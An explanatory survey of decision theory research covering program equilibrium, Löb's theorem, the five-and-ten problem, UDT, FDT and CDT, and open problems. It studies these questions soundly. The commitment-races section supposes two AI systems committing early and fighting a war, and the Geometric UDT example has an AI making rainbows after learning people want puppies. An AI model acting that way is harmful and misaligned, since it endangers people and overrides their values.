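### Programs that read each other's code

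*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that each receive the other's source code and then cooperate or defect. The payoffs here are the same as in the earlier Gauthier example: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

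The set-up dates back at least to the 1980s, when J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs such that neither side would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of Howard and McAfee's program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, form such a pair. But adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

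FairBot instead searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only truths, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. It is harder to see what two FairBots will do against each other, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent.

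In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about formal systems that include arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P" for some statement P, it also proves P. A consistent system therefore proves that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even though one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every statement.

The proof uses a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such sentences using methods Gödel introduced.

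1. Suppose Q is provable. Then the system can also prove that Q is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. So if Q is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if Q is provable, then P.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is equivalent to Q, so the system has now proved Q.
4. Since Q is provable, P follows by step 2.

Consider two FairBots, possibly written by different programmers. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

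1. According to the first program's code, if B is provable, then A. According to the second program's code, if A is provable, then B.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
4. Arithmetic can prove everything up to this point from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
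5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer active on LessWrong, first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't assume that the programs are identical, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect.

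FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does, and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. For the second proof it needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and arithmetic alone cannot establish that no such proof exists. With the payoffs above, the program in the left column earns:

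| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Some readers may prefer FairBot because it cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example, in which a person with a cold treats the virus as a CooperateBot because it has not mutated into something worse, though nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and infecting her friends.

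No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard of optimality and found obstacles to several natural candidates. They also deny that their theorems show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because real agents rarely exchange source code reliably and the searches could take impossibly long. Critch's paper partly addresses the second problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the paper in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the FairBot argument to derive mutual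 cooperation.

These theorems improve on Finney's 2002 argument for cooperation, which needed two runs of the same program. They also show that two players who try to predict each other need not end up in a regress. But they don't refute CDT, because the code a player submits to this game causally affects the opponent's move. Against FairBot, submitting FairBot earns 2, while any program that defects earns 1, so a CDT agent that expects to meet FairBot is willing to submit FairBot too. The theories disagree about what an agent should do when it chooses its act after the other player has read its code.

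### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss two ways for a deterministic agent to work out what would follow from an act it will not perform. The agent can use graphs, as an FDT agent does, or search for proofs. A proof-based UDT agent has its own source code and a program that describes its universe. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, I get that" and performs the act with the highest proved payoff.

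This can fail even in a trivial problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out in code the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

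Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then, given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In ordinary logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, then P. The agent can prove this by reading the two programs.
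5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the five.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the five after proving "If I take the ten, I get nothing." This conditional is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent has not made a logical mistake. More thinking time doesn't help, since the agent fails only if it has enough time to find the proof. An agent therefore cannot safely choose by provable conditionals of this kind without some further restriction.

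Several obvious repairs don't work in general. An agent that accepts the shortest proof about either act takes the ten in the simple version, but if the universe program is harder to analyse, the shortest proof can be a misleading one. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour also isn't enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would also go wrong. It reasonably believes that turning right is dangerous, but this is a bad reason for always turning left.

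The agent could also try every act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. But doing something once at random may have different results from doing it as a policy. A security guard who steals once at random might get away with it, but an employer who can read his character would never hire a guard with a policy of stealing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same difficulty for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of searching for proofs.

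Slepnev published a more successful repair in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Slepnev's agent uses it to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length in some formal system S. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that the agent will not perform some act, it performs that act immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.
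2. Otherwise it finds, for each act, a payoff that S proves would follow. If it can't find one for every act, it gives up.
3. It performs the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent once to fill the opaque box and again to pay out. From that program alone, S proves that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes. Suppose S also proved something misleading, such as "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $42". Since $42 is not $1,000,000, S would then prove that the agent does not one-box. The first rule would then make the agent one-box at once, so S would have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, the misleading proof does not exist, and the agent takes one box. The same argument shows that the agent takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem, where a proof that the ten is worthless would lead the agent to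 take the ten.

The first rule was Vladimir Nesov's idea. It works because S cannot prove in advance what the agent will do, and so cannot rule out the acts the agent doesn't choose. But no computer can contain a halting oracle, and S must be able to prove a payoff for every act. A two-boxer can also object to the third rule. She can agree that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes, because the program calls the same function twice, and still deny that a rational agent chooses by such conditionals. Slepnev's theorem shows that one can state this part of UDT consistently, which was in doubt, but it assumes the link between prediction and choice that a causal decision theorist considers irrelevant.

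### A bet against causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent ends up poorer than a one-boxer but never loses money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer on which a CDT agent does lose money. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

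If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. He pays $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average, so he loses $0.25 on average. EDT agents and other one-boxers decline the offer, which costs them nothing.

A CDT agent calculates differently, because its choice can't change what the seller did yesterday. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that she predicted B1 and B2, and p₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. Then:

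- Probability of money in B1: p₀ + p₂
- Probability of money in B2: p₀ + p₁
- Sum of the two: 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. Buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys one. For example, if p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.4 and p₀ is 0.1, the agent expects to gain $0.80 by buying B2. But once it sees itself buying B2, it agrees with the seller that B2 is probably empty.

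The seller can profit even if her predictions are only modestly accurate. Suppose she correctly predicts which box the buyer will choose only 60% of the time, and puts $2.25 instead of $3 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. A CDT agent still expects to gain at least $0.125 by buying one of the boxes, while the seller makes an average profit of $1 − 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.10 per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, so many people may be predictable enough to lose money this way.

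They then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent cannot bind itself to decline on Tuesday. It expects to buy a box then and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. Turning down both offers would have cost it nothing. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a forum post by Demski, gives a related argument that CDT agents can be exploited through a series of bets.

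A causal decision theorist has a good reply to the Monday version. Schwarz gives it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, where he discusses a similar problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In Ahmed's problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was not wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

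| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will, after choosing its boxes, bet that the prediction was accurate. But each plan with that bet is worse, in both columns, than some plan with the opposite bet. Ahmed concludes that anyone who accepts the dominance argument for two-boxing should also reject CDT's behaviour here. Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the buyer on Monday cannot control what he will do on Tuesday, and paying $0.20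 is the best he can do now. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that an EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday. They still find CDT's inconsistency troubling because nothing relevant happens between the two days, whereas in Newcomb's problem an agent loses causal control over the opaque box once the predictor has examined the agent.

Schwarz's reply does not help with the single offer on Tuesday. A causal decision theorist can defend buying a box then by saying that someone who declines has probably passed up two full boxes, because the seller probably predicted that he would decline. This resembles the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but a two-boxer can say that he took all the money available to him. The buyer of B1 usually can't, because B1 is usually empty and B2 usually has $3 in it. He would have done better with B2 or with no box,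 and he knew before buying that he would come to think so.

The buyer could try to be unpredictable by tossing a coin, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers the coin to the better-looking box, and the seller can discourage tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it. Some causal decision theorists require an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who is sure of performing it. Without the coin, none of the three options is ratifiable. CDT agents that follow the policy they would have chosen beforehand avoid paying on Monday, but still buy a box if Tuesday's offer is the only decision they face. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter formalized CDT and EDT for sequences of decisions in 2015, and Oesterheld and Conitzer list that work among the relatives of this policy version. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear how far back an agent should go to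 choose its policy. If it goes back to a choice it faced before the predictor examined it, even one about whether to eat a peppermint, its verdict on Newcomb's problem could change.

A more promising repair replaces the buyer's single set of probabilities with several, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he declines the offer. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that guarantees him $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The qualifier "orthodox" is needed, because the repaired theory avoids the loss and still keeps both two-boxing and the dominance principle. Their result is a clear example of progress by elimination, since causal decision theorists have to change their theory or accept the loss, though they don't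 have to take one box.

### Fair problems and the best program

None of these results shows that UDT or FDT is the best theory overall, even among the "fair" problems to which Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim. Fairness has a simple formal definition in provability logic, the branch of logic used in the FairBot proof: a problem is fair if any two agents that perform the same act get the same outcome.

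On this definition, no theory does best in every fair problem, because Yudkowsky and Soares's example of punishing whoever acts like an FDT agent can be adapted to any theory T whose choices we can work out. For example, a problem could offer two acts, paying $5 for the one T would choose in that problem and $10 for the other.

Researchers connected with MIRI proved a more encouraging result about proof-based UDT. For every provably fair problem, the agent can find the best act if its designer adds certain true axioms to arithmetic. A fair problem attaches a fixed outcome to each act, so adding a list of those outcomes is enough. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces these separate lists with one sufficiently strong axiom of consistency. The negative result still holds, because an agent with the new axioms follows a slightly different theory, and one can construct another problem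 that defeats it.

The positive result also fails for some problems in which the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do instead of running the agent's program. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), had noticed a related difficulty in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. If the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, the predictor can foresee that the agent will work out the prediction and then take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

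All of these agents start with a complete program for their universe, which no real agent has. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't store an exact model of that world. UDT makes sense only if an earlier self could have foreseen every possible situation. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy connected the study of agents inside their environment with non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent considers. She thinks any proof about the safety of such agents will have to deal with this problem.

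Even with a complete model, the theorems about which agent does best in a problem depend on what stays fixed when one program replaces another. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, changing the program changes the contents of the opaque box, so the one-boxing program wins. Two-boxers such as Schwarz hold the contents fixed instead. Philosophers who have reviewed the new theories disagree mainly about which of these comparisons defines success.

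Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that has the structure of counterfactual mugging but needs no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob reasons well about Alice and does best by stating his true belief. If Alice always hides her card, p is ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on high cards and 50 cents on average. Suppose Alice plays once and draws a low card. A UDT agent would hide it, because always hiding has the better average over both cards. Someone who judges her act by what she will lose now can accept this arithmetic and still advise her to show the card.

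## Problems the new theories exposed

The theorems about UDT mostly concern agents that have a complete program for their world and, in some cases, unlimited time to think. Many of the theory's difficulties appear without those assumptions or when several such agents interact. In September 2023 Dai listed the ones he considered most serious in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He wrote that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had instead said that the work shows decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized, with many major open problems instead of just Newcomb's.

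Dai added that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. In a later comment he called his criticism "probably not fair to MIRI", because he didn't think he had objected when MIRI sent him drafts. UDT had looked like a clear advance to him too in its early days, because it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. His post lists seven problems that he had tried to solve, or hoped others would, before he mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. As far as he knew, none had a definitive solution, and most were "wide open".

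### Supposing that a computation returned something else

To compare two acts, an FDT agent has to work out what would follow if its decision function returned each of them. The function returns only one, so reasoning about the other requires a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a computation returned an output that it does not return.

Suppose an agent's program takes one box if 91 is prime and both boxes otherwise. Since 91 = 7 × 13, it takes both. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent must suppose that the program returned "one box". If the agent keeps the program's text fixed, it must also suppose that 91 is prime, and then it is unclear what a shop's till would show when it multiplies 7 by 13. If the agent keeps arithmetic fixed, the text no longer produces the supposed output, and it is unclear whether a predictor running a copy of the text would get "one box" or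 "both boxes". The agent reaches FDT's verdict only if it supposes that the predictor's answer changes and the till's does not, and FDT has no general rule that requires this.

The agent could instead treat its output as an uncertain fact and estimate the probability of each payoff given that output. Dai lists as open questions which method is right and whether either leads to reasonable decisions. Under the second method, an agent that is nearly certain what it will do has little basis for estimating the payoffs of any other output. The five-and-ten problem is the corresponding failure for agents that rely on proofs.

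In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz found it unclear why Yudkowsky and Soares suppose a mathematical falsehood. One could instead suppose that the agent had a different program, which is at least possible. But then one must say whether the predictor examined the different program or the actual one, and one-boxers and two-boxers will disagree about that.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a way around the problem. Its agents are uncertain about both their own policy and their surroundings, and they treat the two as connected when other agents function similarly to them. An agent can then use its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and calculate the consequences by ordinary Bayesian inference. The paper claims that this yields the behaviour FDT aims for without logical counterfactuals, which it describes as "not yet mathematically well-defined".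 If the claim is right, some of FDT's recommendations don't depend on logical counterfactuals. But such an agent reasons from evidence, as an EDT agent does, so someone who adopted FDT to avoid EDT's mistakes would want to know how it handles cases like the XOR blackmail.

### Facts that the agent could work out

Under UDT1.1, an agent doesn't update on what it sees, but it can use whatever mathematics it has worked out. Suppose Omega bases its offer on a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a probability of ½, and paying is worth $4,950 on average, as before. If an agent has calculated the digit and found that it is in the case where Omega asks it to pay, it knows the other case is mathematically impossible. Under UDT1.1 it gives that case no weight, so it refuses. An agent that still paid would be logically updateless,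 meaning it also chose using the mathematical beliefs it held before the calculation.

Updating on mathematical facts can also lose an agent money, even if paying for the sake of an impossible world may seem absurd. In a problem known as "agent simulates predictor", an agent faces Newcomb's problem with far more computing power than its predictor. The predictor foresees that the agent will work out the prediction, treat it as a fixed fact and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a person who could not simulate the predictor, and would take one box, might have got the million. cousin_it listed a similar case in 2010, the "stupid winner" paradox. Two players each write down a sum of money, and each gets that sum if the two add up to $10 or less, but otherwise they get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human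 who plays against one can demand $9, knowing that it will foresee the demand and ask for $1.

Nesov replied in 2010 that there was nothing to be surprised about, because the predictor does not depend on the agent's decision and might as well be a rock. Drescher answered that this is true only in UDT's own sense of "depend", and that the question is whether UDT uses the right sense. Dai returned to the exchange in 2023, pointing out that the predictor leaves the box empty because it has reasoned about how UDT1.1 agents think, which a rock cannot do. Nesov said he now preferred a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to.

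An agent that can run simulations could fix its policy before running them, but it needs some way to decide when to stop thinking. It needs some mathematics to calculate payoffs. If it looks at each mathematical result before deciding whether to use it, the result may already have influenced it. If it decides early, it relies on mathematical beliefs that may be badly wrong. In the replies to Dai's 2023 post, a researcher reported that he and Demski were trying to formalize logical updatelessness with algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and that they had already run into several of the other problems on Dai's list.

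### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 0 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer.

Daniel Kokotajlo generalized this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that chooses only by consequences gives in to commitments it learns about, and benefits when others learn about its own. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it finds out what the other has done. Kokotajlo stresses that "before" does not refer to clock time, because a driver can learn about the other just by working out what he will probably do, and may then feel obliged to swerve. So each side can gain by committing before it has thought much.

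With the payoffs above, a driver who would otherwise have to swerve does better by committing to go straight if she thinks the chance of meeting another committed driver is below 10%. If two drivers both put the chance at 5%, both commit and they crash. In Kokotajlo's own example, two AI systems commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define a fair demand slightly differently. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

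One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and commit more carefully. Kokotajlo answers that they are under pressure to commit before they know as much as they eventually will. He also thinks human experience offers limited reassurance, because a program can bind itself far more reliably than a person can. However, he is not certain that the problem is big. People who keep their options open also avoid many crashes, and his argument does not establish how often committing early would help.

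Proposed solutions have been fragile. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw, and kept only the weaker claim that the method could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster. Research has continued, and in April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

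### Committing without knowing all the possibilities

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked something. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a version of the game of chicken in which a predictor moves first and the other driver, Alice, sees its move before making her own. An ordinary predictor goes straight if it foresees that Alice would then swerve, and swerves if it foresees that she would go straight regardless. Against this predictor, Alice should go straight whatever she sees.

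A "crazy" predictor, by contrast, always goes straight. If c is the probability that Alice has met one, her two policies are worth:

- Always go straight: −10c
- Swerve on seeing the predictor go straight: −1

Alice should be willing to swerve if c is above 0.1. Now suppose she first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees the predictor go straight. A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to its original policy and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An "open-minded" one asks what probability it should have assigned the new possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best with that probability. If Alice is open-minded and her answer is ½, she swerves.

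Open-mindedness makes her exploitable. An ordinary predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both unexploitable in this way and optimal by the agent's revised probabilities, and they prefer optimality.

Demski found that a similar difficulty arises even when the agent thinks of nothing new. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega asks for another $100 every week because of the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. A UDT agent pays forever, because the same comparison favors paying each time. By the hundredth week it has handed over $10,000 to benefit a world it has always known to be unreal. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and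 to feel worse if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

His other example is about strange possibilities in an agent's initial probabilities. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to living in Lizard World, where lizards will pay it $500,000 if its policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If it lives on Earth, it will certainly meet Omega once.

- Pay Omega: 0.99 × 4,950 ≈ 4,900
- Refuse: 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000

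The agent refuses, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth. To learn about the world, an agent needs to start with a broad range of hypotheses, which will include many Lizard Worlds. UDT agents therefore pay in counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in their initial probabilities interferes.

Demski considers a compromise he calls eventual learning. The agent follows UDT using probabilities that take in its observations up to some past date, and that date keeps moving forward. Such an agent eventually stops paying on the old coin, but if it learns slowly enough, it could still pay when Omega tosses a new coin every week. However, it will sometimes wish it had bound itself in advance, which UDT was supposed to prevent. Demski replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that UDT agents would keep their own rule either. In March 2025, *Understanding Trust*, by Demski,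 Hsia and Rapoport, sketched some basic results on whether agents would keep their own rule, for several versions of UDT. These results apply to a real agent only if it meets their conditions.

Demski's most concrete proposal is *Geometric UDT* (2025). People build an AI without knowing whether human values favour puppies or rainbows, and give each possibility a probability of ½. The AI will soon be able to find out. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that, whichever they value, they want it equally in the world where their values are different. The policies then compare as follows:

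| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Whatever people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT agent makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. Under Demski's proposal, the hypotheses bargain over the policy. Each hypothesis gets at least what it would get from an agent that updates normally, and the agent departs from normal updating only to maximize the product of the hypotheses' gains. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the agent gives people what they value.

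A commenter thought rainbows were the right answer, since the people described don't mind which world they are in and rainbows are easier to produce. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds represent what people want, but wrong if they represent uncertainty about what people want. He also acknowledged a serious flaw in the method. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no outcome is an improvement under both, so the product is never above zero and the method cannot recommend a change that would be better under all the other hypotheses. A very broad set of hypotheses would contain many such pairs.

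### A few defectors among cooperators

Dai's list also includes a problem about populations, known as 2TDT-1CDT. Most agents follow TDT or UDT and a few follow CDT. The agents all know the proportions but can't tell which theory any other agent follows. Each plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a randomly chosen opponent, with the payoffs from Gauthier's argument above: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

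Let t be the share of TDT agents. They all reason alike, so either all of them cooperate or all defect. Defecting brings each of them 1. If they cooperate, the averages are:

- TDT agent: 2t
- CDT agent: 3t + (1 − t) = 1 + 2t

The TDT agents cooperate if t is above ½. With t = 0.9, they average 1.8, while the CDT agents average 2.8. A CDT agent in this population should avoid becoming a TDT agent or handing its decisions to one. Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT, which is that agents following other theories would want to switch to it. He also asks how people can know that they are not in the CDT agent's position. Nesov considered the problem resolved in 2010, but according to Dai, Yudkowsky eventually thought it might be a real issue.

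Some readers thought the advantage had little to do with decision theory. One compared it to being able to cheat when everyone else believes they can't. Dai answered that nobody in the example is deceived, since everyone knows the proportions. Another suggested that any small group does well if each group maximizes its own average, because the large group suffers most of the harm from its own defections. Dai replied that the situation is not symmetrical, because a few TDT agents in a population of mostly CDT agents have no such advantage.

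Kosoy gave the most detailed answer, arguing that no theory can do best against every opponent. Her example was the game of chicken, in which any sensible agent swerves if its opponent is a rock, which cannot swerve. If an ideal theory fixed a single outcome for every game, two of its users would have to share the gains equally, and the rock would do better against one of them than either would against the other. Dai objected that a rock is not a decision theory, so nobody has to decide whether to become a rock.

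Kosoy's own agents work with sets of probability distributions and look for payoffs they can guarantee. Each starts by demanding its best possible outcome and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can secure what its members demand. In Dai's example, three identical agents end up cooperating, but if one lowers its demands much more slowly, it may defect while the other two cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore switch to a slow version of this theory without losing its advantage. Kosoy withdrew some of her earlier claims as confused during the exchange. Dai found the account plausible if the mathematics works out, though he would be dissatisfied if an agent's starting assumptions were arbitrary.

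### Preferences about "me"

UDT1's utility function has no indexical preferences, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now". In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things if they live in different countries.

Copying makes selfish preferences unstable. Suppose someone is about to be duplicated, and the copy in the left-hand room can keep one chocolate or give it up so that the other copy gets three. Before the duplication, she has equal reason to care about both copies, so she wants the left-hand copy to give up the chocolate. But if she is selfish and then finds herself in the left-hand room, she keeps it. She would have paid beforehand to bind herself to giving it up, so her preferences are not reflectively consistent. Dai says that UDT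 "solves" this only by assuming that agents have no selfish preferences, although humans seem to have them.

Kosoy thinks that rational copies should settle the disagreement by bargaining among themselves, as a person might with a future self who wants to spend the savings. But her theory of agents embedded in the physical world cannot easily represent some human values. One way to include them is to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, but she dislikes that solution. Another reader proposed giving the original priority over the copies, which works only when it is clear which one is the original.

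The same theory of choice turns disagreements about anthropic probability into disagreements about values. In a version of Sleeping Beauty that Armstrong discusses, a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person may buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and all of them will make the same choice. Someone who cares about the total welfare of everyone created should pay up to 67 cents, and someone who cares about the average should pay up to 50 cents. Beauty reached the same two prices depending on whether the seller honoured every ticket or only one, but here the bet is the same and only the buyers' values differ. Armstrong therefore doesn't use anthropic probabilities and asks how much each copy cares about the others.

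In 2023 Dai, who had pioneered this approach, saw no good reason to think it wrong but doubted that it was a full solution. If the probabilities are really preferences, someone still has to show either which preferences are correct or that none are more correct than others, and he noted that philosophers do not have "a great track record" with ethical problems. The approach may also be missing something, because a person who went through many such experiments would remember some proportion of heads, and it is odd to say that what she should expect to remember depends on how much she cares about her copies.

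### Reasoning without one's source code

A UDT agent has its own program and inputs as strings of symbols, so which other programs will give the same answer is at least a definite mathematical question. People have no such description of themselves. Suppose voting takes someone an hour that she values at $10, and each extra vote for her side has an expected benefit of $1. If her decision settles only her own vote, she should stay home. If it also settles the votes of ten people who think as she does, the benefit is $11 and she should vote, but with only eight such people the benefit is $9 and she should not.

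One reader told Dai that people already reason this way, for example when they ask what would happen if nobody voted or everyone littered. The reader added that it is enough to know something about the origins of other people's thinking. That may be enough to show that some connection exists, but a voter also needs to know how many people her reasoning covers, and "people like me" can mean a family or half the electorate.

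*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) applies FDT to people in an unusually favourable setting. Participants submit strategies for a game in which players can read each other's strategies. Those who want to maximize total welfare have the same evidence and objective, so the paper treats their submissions as a single choice. It concludes that altruism works best when it is conditional. The same conclusion follows if each participant takes the others' choices as given. The example shows that one can apply FDT without comparing source code. It does not help with the voter, because she would have to estimate how far others share her reasoning, and the paper assumes that participants with the same objective do.

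### New questions or a failing programme

Several of these problems would exist even if nobody had proposed UDT. CDT agents can also gain by committing early in chicken, and selfish people would disagree with their copies under any theory of choice. Work on UDT made such problems easier to see, and some of them expose assumptions that were hidden in the older debate. Demski's lizards show that the standard verdict on counterfactual mugging depends on the agent starting with suitable probabilities. The mixed population shows that whether an agent should want to follow a theory can depend on how many others already follow it. These questions therefore do more than lengthen the list of open problems, as new questions must to count as progress.

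Logical counterfactuals are a less favourable case. A CDT agent doesn't need them, so FDT's defenders have taken on a problem that two-boxers can avoid. The repairs to UDT have also weakened its original appeal, which was that its agents never wish they had bound themselves in advance. An eventual learner sometimes does wish this, an open-minded Alice can be exploited, and Geometric UDT has the agent act on probabilities other than the ones it believes. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) suggests that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they get stuck with bad initial beliefs and fail to coordinate.

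Kosoy and Dai drew different conclusions from much the same history. Kosoy thinks that none of the old formal versions of UDT is correct, but that later work supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations. In Dai's experience, an approach that looks close to solving a philosophical problem usually runs into new ones.

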